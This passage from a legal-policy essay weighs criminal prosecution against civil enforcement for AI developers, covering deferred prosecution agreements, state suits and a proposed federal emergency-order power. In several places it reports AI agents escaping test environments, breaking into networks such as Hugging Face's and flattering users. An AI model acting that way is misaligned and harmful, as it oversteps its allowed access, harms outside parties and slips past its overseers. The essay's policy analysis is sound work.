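A deferred prosecution agreement with a developer could require things that no statute does, such as outside testing before each release or a right for safety staff to report directly to the board. That would be especially valuable if Congress had displaced state safety rules without replacing them. But prosecutors would be writing safety policy for one company at a time, in private and without technical staff, and the agreement's requirements would lapse after three years.

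Judicial review, as in Britain, would answer some of this criticism, and so would a change to the sentencing guidelines. Individuals who reoffend after a deferral get a heavier sentence, but a company's earlier DPAs don't count toward its record under the guidelines, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines*.

### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

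The Justice Department has become more willing to let companies off altogether. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), a law firm's annual count, found 74 corporate settlements and public decisions not to prosecute in 2025, down from 104 the year before. Only 14 were DPAs or NPAs. Total recoveries fell from about $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion, including $3.1 billion from guilty pleas in 2025. Gibson Dunn warns against drawing strong conclusions from one year, because most of the cases began under the previous administration and investigations always slow down when the government changes.

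In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division announced new priorities, including health care fraud, tariff evasion and drug cartels, and narrowed its use of monitors. It also ended several existing monitorships early. Given what Gallo and colleagues found, these changes cut back the part of the agreements with the best evidence behind it.

On March 10, 2026, the Department of Justice extended a similar approach to nearly all corporate crime outside antitrust. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as especially serious misconduct or a history of offending. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the company then pays no penalty and has no monitor, though it must still give up its profits from the crime. A company that falls slightly short can expect an NPA, and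 prosecutors decide the remaining cases at their discretion, according to the National Law Review. *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a guide by the law firm AGG, notes that the policy takes a broader view of what counts as reoffending.

For the hypothetical developer that made $500 million by skipping its tests, reporting the crime means giving up the $500 million and paying nothing more. If it keeps quiet, it has a 90% chance of keeping the money and a 10% chance of losing it and paying a $1 billion fine, for an average gain of $350 million. Reporting becomes the better choice only when the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. The policy therefore depends on the risk that whistleblowers or regulators will reveal the crime first, and a federal law that displaced state incident reporting and employee protections would weaken it.

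Companies can also hope for a pardon. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned HDR Global Trading, which runs the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, along with its founders. This was apparently the first time a president had pardoned a company. HDR had pleaded guilty to ignoring rules against money laundering, and a judge had fined it $100 million two months earlier.

### State prosecutors

A presidential pardon does not cover state crimes, and the new federal policy does not bind state prosecutors. They can make their own deals, but few have done so with large companies. State diversion laws are mostly written for individuals. In New York, for example, a court can suspend a misdemeanour case for six months and then dismiss it, which works better for minor offences by individuals than for a company that needs three years of supervision. Prosecutors can also agree to hold back a charge, and attorneys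 general can accept a civil settlement instead.

Nobody knows exactly how often states defer cases against companies. Baughman notes in *Prosecution Deferred* that data on state and local prosecutors' use of deferral have long been lacking, and no public registry collects their corporate agreements. The best-known are the Manhattan district attorney's deferred prosecution agreements with international banks, usually signed alongside federal prosecutors. Standard Chartered signed one in 2012 over payments that evaded sanctions, and prosecutors extended it more than once as further violations emerged.

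A California case is a closer model for AI. In April 2022, six district attorneys, with no federal prosecutor involved, agreed not to pursue criminal cases against PG&E over two more wildfires. The company paid about $55 million and accepted five years of oversight by an independent safety monitor, longer than most federal agreements last. A group of district attorneys could offer an AI developer the same terms after a death if they had a credible homicide charge to give up and could find a monitor who understood the technology.

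## What can criminal law do that civil enforcement cannot, and the reverse?

Florida is pursuing OpenAI through a criminal investigation and a civil suit at the same time. The suit accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state can win the suit without proving that either of them wanted anyone harmed.

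### The civil actions of 2026

On June 12, 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena. It covered documents on advertising, health data, children and "model sycophancy", the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). The coalition had 42 members, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (The Innovation Attorney) explains that in such investigations one office leads and the states share what they learn, so the company answers one subpoena instead of dozens.

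On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. The states argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI answered that it has built strong protections for young users, including parental controls. The suits rely on consumer protection law, which has already produced very large payments. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. That is more than six times Volkswagen's $2.8 billion criminal fine.

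The same day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants records of security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Both companies had reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

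### Comparing the routes

| What AI safety needs | Criminal prosecution | Civil action by an agency or attorney general | Private lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action before harm | Only if the risky act is itself a crime | Orders and injunctions | Rare |
| Technical supervision | A monitor, usually for about three years | Orders that can last 20 years | Almost none |
| Speed | Often years | Days for an emergency order, years for a contested suit | Usually years |
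| Proof | Usually a guilty mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Often no guilty mind, more likely than not | Breach and harm, more likely than not |
| Compensation | Restitution after a conviction | Sometimes part of a settlement | The main purpose |
| Reach to individuals | Prison | Fines, bans and personal orders | Damages, often paid by an insurer |

Civil enforcement can seek to restrict a company before harm occurs. Arkansas, one of the eight states, wants a pause on advanced model testing and up to $10,000 per violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each misled user as a violation, 100,000 users could cost OpenAI up to $1 billion. No prosecutor could ask for the pause at the start of a case, because a criminal court punishes conduct that has already happened. It can restrict a company's business only in limited ways,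 such as through probation after a conviction.

Consumer protection law is not well suited to the most serious risks. Under it, a statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something important, whatever the company intended. Florida's complaint applies this rule by comparing OpenAI's advertisements, which promised parents "always-on teen safety protections", with what allegedly happened to users, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

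But an AI agent can also attack someone who never bought anything. Fifteen states allege that an experimental OpenAI model broke into several networks in July 2026, including Hugging Face's, which hosts AI models (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). No advertisement misled Hugging Face. The FTC could call the break-in "unfair" instead, but would have to show that consumers suffered substantial injury.

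The FTC can supervise a company for much longer than prosecutors usually can. It usually can't fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive act, but it can obtain an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. These orders typically last 20 years and often require regular outside assessments. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order. A deferred prosecution agreement would have expired long before then. But the FTC has few people who could judge an AI laboratory's safety tests, so it would depend on the outside assessors, whom the company usually pays.

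Criminal charges can take longer than other government action. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that on the day the states served their subpoena, the Trump administration directed Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two of its models on national security grounds. In the Uber case, prosecutors took 29 months to charge the safety driver.

Prosecutors can secure evidence faster than civil regulators. French police searched X's Paris office a month after two members of parliament complained about Grok. A search warrant gives a company little time to delete evidence, whereas the FTC has to ask a court to enforce its demands if the company refuses.

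A criminal investigation can also obstruct a civil one. Under the Fifth Amendment, people can refuse to answer questions if their answers might help convict them. An OpenAI executive summoned by the FTC could stay silent while Florida's criminal investigation was open. The company has no such right and would still have to hand over its documents, but the FTC would lose the testimony of the people who made the decisions.

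Injured people mostly get money by suing, and OpenAI already faces dozens of private suits. A conviction helps them, because a company generally can't deny in a later civil case what a criminal jury has found. But damages deter less when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. If a company worth $20 billion takes a risk that could cause $200 billion of damage, it stands to lose only a tenth of the harm. A larger fine would not help, because the company could not pay that either. The threat of prison still works, because it does not depend on what the company owns.

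Civil law, like criminal law, can reach individual executives. In 2023 the FTC finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company whose poor security had exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. The order also requires Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at any sizeable company he later runs that collects personal data. An employer or insurer can often pay an executive's civil penalties or damages, but executives must serve prison sentences themselves.

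### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described how a regulator can combine these tools. Their enforcement pyramid rises from persuasion at the base through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and licence suspension to permanent loss of the licence at the tip. The regulator starts at the bottom with most companies, moves up if a company resists and back down if it cooperates.

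Severe penalties matter even if the regulator seldom uses them. A company that knows the regulator can escalate has a reason to settle problems informally, and a regulator that can escalate can be patient. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator with only one drastic sanction is weak. If officials can respond to a late safety report only by prosecuting, they will usually do nothing, and companies will know it.

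The House ban would have put states in much the same position, with little except prosecution to enforce AI-specific safety rules.

The current actions against OpenAI only superficially resemble an enforcement pyramid, because they come from different officials with different aims. Fifteen states have written to demand transparency, a larger coalition has issued a subpoena, eight states have sued for penalties and Florida has opened a criminal investigation. None of these officials can promise OpenAI that the others will ease off if it cooperates.

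Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, who study regulation, objected that starting at the base of the enforcement pyramid, with the mildest measures, is wrong when the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. A regulator shouldn't begin with a letter if it believes that a model is about to help someone release a pathogen. The Senate's negotiators seem to share that concern. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they were considering a power to block the release of unsafe models and a duty to design products to prevent catastrophic risks.

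### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes suspension the first response to catastrophic risk and punishment the backup. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even one the developer uses only internally.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would require a written finding and last 90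 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

Disobeying an order would bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Wilfully disobeying one, or wilfully directing someone else to, would be a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Breaching the bill's other duties, such as publishing a framework and reporting incidents, would bring only civil penalties.

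The daily penalty is large enough to deter a company that expects the government to collect it. In the earlier example, a developer gained $500 million by releasing a model three months early. If it violated an order by doing so, 90 days of penalties could total as much as $900 million. At that maximum, the expected penalty would exceed the gain if the chance of paying were above 56%. That chance should be high, because the government would already be watching the model named in the order.

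### Why an order is easier to enforce than a homicide law

Suppose the Secretary serves a laboratory with an order to stop running a model, and a vice-president who has read the order tells his team to keep the model running until it finishes a profitable job. A wilful violation usually requires that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors could prove one with the record of delivery, the vice-president's message and the computer logs. Because federal courts attribute an employee's crime to the company, the same evidence would be enough to convict the laboratory.

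A manslaughter case over the same model would be far harder, since prosecutors would have to prove recklessness and trace someone's death to the model. An order settles most of the argument about recklessness in advance, because the Secretary has already judged the risk and told the company exactly what to stop. Breaching the order is a crime even if nobody is hurt.

Prosecutors have used this approach to convict a chief executive under mining law. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Prosecutors charged Don Blankenship, who ran the mine's owner, Massey Energy, with conspiring to break federal mine safety standards, rather than with killing the miners. Inspectors had cited the mine for violating those standards hundreds of times. A jury convicted him of that misdemeanour in 2015 and acquitted him of felony charges about what he had told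 investors and regulators. He served a year in prison.

An order would leave some room for dispute about state of mind. The FRONTIER Act's orders would also cover new models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, and an engineer could honestly believe that a new model fell outside that wording. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that an honest misunderstanding of what the law requires can defeat a charge of wilfulness, but that believing the law to be invalid cannot. If courts applied the same approach here, a developer would have a defence if it had honestly misread the order, but not if it merely thought the order unconstitutional.

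The bill also limits a defendant's ability to contest the order. Nobody could challenge the validity of a final order in an enforcement case, and no court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court allowed a similar restriction for wartime price controls, because traders could get the controls reviewed in court another way. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987) it required some meaningful judicial review when an agency's decision plays a critical part in a criminal conviction. A charge of violating a final order would probably pass that test, but a charge of violating a provisional order would be much more doubtful if the order lapsed after 45 days with no final order, because there would have been no review.

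The larger gap is that the crime exists only once an official has acted. If the Secretary misses a danger, or sees it and decides to do nothing, prosecutors have no case under section 8. Section 8 also excludes most of what the states are suing OpenAI over, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to kill himself, because that does not threaten more than 50 people in a single incident.

An injunction won in a civil suit can also create the kind of clear duty that makes a later criminal case easy to prove. If Arkansas won its pause on testing, for example, an executive who deliberately ignored the court's order could go to jail for contempt.

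### Whether prosecution would discourage testing and reporting

The results of a safety test can later prove that a manager knew of a danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to test less, write less down and report as little as the law allows. In 1994, Jennifer Arlen described the general problem that a company that polices itself prevents some crimes but also uncovers others for which it is liable. If the penalty for those crimes is high enough, the company is better off not looking for them.

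Much of what the public knows about AI agents breaking into computer systems comes from developers' own searches. Anthropic found three such incidents in late July 2026, after a competitor's disclosure led it to search its records. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the earliest dated from April and that the two affected organizations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had feared prosecution enough not to search, the incidents might have stayed hidden.

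Outside testers may also worry about being investigated. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation includes METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The FTC may only want METR's evidence about the developers, but an evaluator that expects a government demand for evidence after each test has a reason to run fewer tests.

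Aviation has long encouraged people to report mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports and began removing the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

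Denmark tried something similar for its air traffic controllers in 2001, with a law that made reporting compulsory but kept reports confidential and protected most people who filed them. Controllers submitted about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. The law changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the protection. Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that the threat of punishment does discourage reporting. After prosecutors charged controllers over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport in 1998, incident reports fell by about half, according to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker.

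The evidence from medicine is more mixed. In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, found that hospital units with more open managers had more recorded medication errors, probably because their nurses felt safe admitting them. But in 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems recorded only 14% of the events that harmed patients. Prosecutions of nurses and doctors were very rare. Staff often failed to report an event because they did not realize they should, and removing the threat of prosecution would not have solved that.

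The case of RaDonda Vaught, a Tennessee nurse, made many health workers more anxious. In December 2017 she gave Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient, a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and Murphey died. Vaught told her colleagues about the mistake at once. Prosecutors charged her more than a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Nursing organizations warned that the verdict would make others hide their errors, and in 2024 Kentucky passed a law protecting health workers from prosecution for most unintentional mistakes.

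These examples mostly concern individuals reporting honest mistakes. An AI company, by contrast, can weigh the legal risk of each test before deciding whether to run it. Whether the threat of prosecution leads it to test less depends heavily on whether testing is compulsory. A company that skips a required test commits a violation, but one that skips a voluntary test, as tests would have been under the House ban, may only risk a finding of negligence later, and only if someone is harmed.

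Whether companies report incidents also depends on who receives the reports. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours through a confidential channel. But state attorneys general who opted in to enforce the bill would receive the same reports, and nothing in the bill prevents prosecutors from using a report against the company that filed it. An arrangement based on NASA's programme would probably work better. A body with no power to punish would receive reports of near misses, and companies that reported promptly would be protected from penalties over them. Companies that lied or concealed a danger should not be protected.

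### Whether personal liability gives safety staff more influence

If a chief executive could go to prison for what their laboratory does, its head of safety could get the executive's attention much more easily. Legislators have tried to create that kind of pressure with two laws.

After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company to certify its financial reports personally. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully can bring up to 20. Many chief executives then required the managers below them to certify their own figures, so managers had to report in writing problems that had once stayed within their divisions.

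The measured effects are modest. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies manipulated their accounting figures less after the Act but partly made up for it by changing real decisions, such as cutting research spending to hit a profit target. Manipulated accounts can make a certificate false, but cutting research is legal. A developer's executives might likewise comply with a certificate about safety tests but take more risk in areas it doesn't cover. Other reforms and the scandals themselves also changed companies' behaviour in those years, so the study can't isolate the effect of personal certification.

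Convictions for false certification have been rare. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for it. Five of his former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but a jury accepted that he had not known about it and acquitted him in 2005.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, relies mainly on civil penalties. Every bank must give its regulators a document listing each senior manager's responsibilities. Regulators can fine a manager if something goes wrong in his area and they show that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Recklessly causing a bank to fail is also a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors have apparently never charged anyone with it.

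One penalty under the regime resembles what might follow a bad AI release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system that didn't work properly, and many of them were locked out of their accounts. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had accepted a supplier's assurance that the system was ready without checking it adequately. In 2023 regulators fined him £81,620. They had to prove only that he should have done more to find out whether the system was ready, not that he knew it would fail.

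In a survey that one of the regulators published in 2020, about 95% of respondents said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But these were bankers answering their own regulator, which gave them a reason to say so, and there is no comparable group of banks without the regime. The regime's design offers a more useful lesson. It does not need the threat of prison to ensure that a safety engineer at a bank knows which executive is personally responsible for her subject, and that the executive knows ignoring her will be held against him.

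### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in 2019 that people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, she argued, a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company that built it.

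Prosecutors can charge one worker even when the organization's conduct contributed to a death. They charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash, although Uber's own choices had contributed. In Vaught's case, prosecutors charged only the nurse, although the hospital had not reported the fatal error to state regulators as the law required. Federal inspectors learned of the error from an anonymous tip and found serious failings in the hospital's safeguards.

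Criminal law is more likely than civil law to put the blame on an individual employee, because prosecutors usually need a guilty employee to convict a company, while a victim can sue a company without identifying the person at fault. Companies also have a reason to offer up an employee, since prosecutors give them credit for identifying the people involved.

There are two good replies. Juries sometimes recognize a scapegoat, as the one that acquitted Boeing's former technical pilot may have done. Legislators can also decide in advance who will answer for a system, as the British regime does and as Abbott and Sarch propose for AI. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act partly does this by punishing anyone who directs a violation, so a manager couldn't escape liability by having an engineer restart the model. But if a company can choose its responsible person freely, it may pick someone with an impressive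 title and no power to stop a release, so the law would have to require that the person have that power.

### Politically chosen targets

Anthropic warned investors that it was likely to remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC demanded testimony from its executives on October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic presented its share offering to investors. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning. The evidence for this is thin, because the FTC had sent OpenAI similar document demands and said that people at other AI companies, which it didn't name, had also received demands to testify. But the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, so the investigation has a tie to the White House.

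The states' choices of whom to sue also look partisan. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, while the two that sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok in November, Virginia and Oregon, have Democratic ones. In 2023, by contrast, 42 attorneys general from both parties joined the litigation against Meta. Ten suits are too few to prove bias, and Arizona's Democratic attorney general also sued OpenAI.

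Courts offer little help to a company that suspects its prosecution is politically motivated. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a defendant claiming selective prosecution must show that the government did not prosecute others in a similar position. There are few frontier developers, and their models and incidents differ, so a company would struggle to find a close enough match.

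Criminal cases have stronger safeguards once they begin. Federal felony charges normally need a grand jury's approval, and a conviction needs a unanimous trial jury and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The FTC can issue civil demands without any of these, and answering 50 pages of them is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong. The greater danger with criminal law comes before any jury is involved, because announcing an investigation can frighten investors and customers, and prosecutors rarely have to explain why they chose a company.

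Clear rules leave officials less room to choose their targets. Under section 8, the Secretary would have to send each emergency order to Congress within three days, publish final orders with reasons and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked. A Secretary could still spare a favoured company by issuing no order, and the bill gives nobody a way to force the Secretary to act. State prosecutors and attorneys general could act against that company under general law, but they choose their targets for political reasons too.
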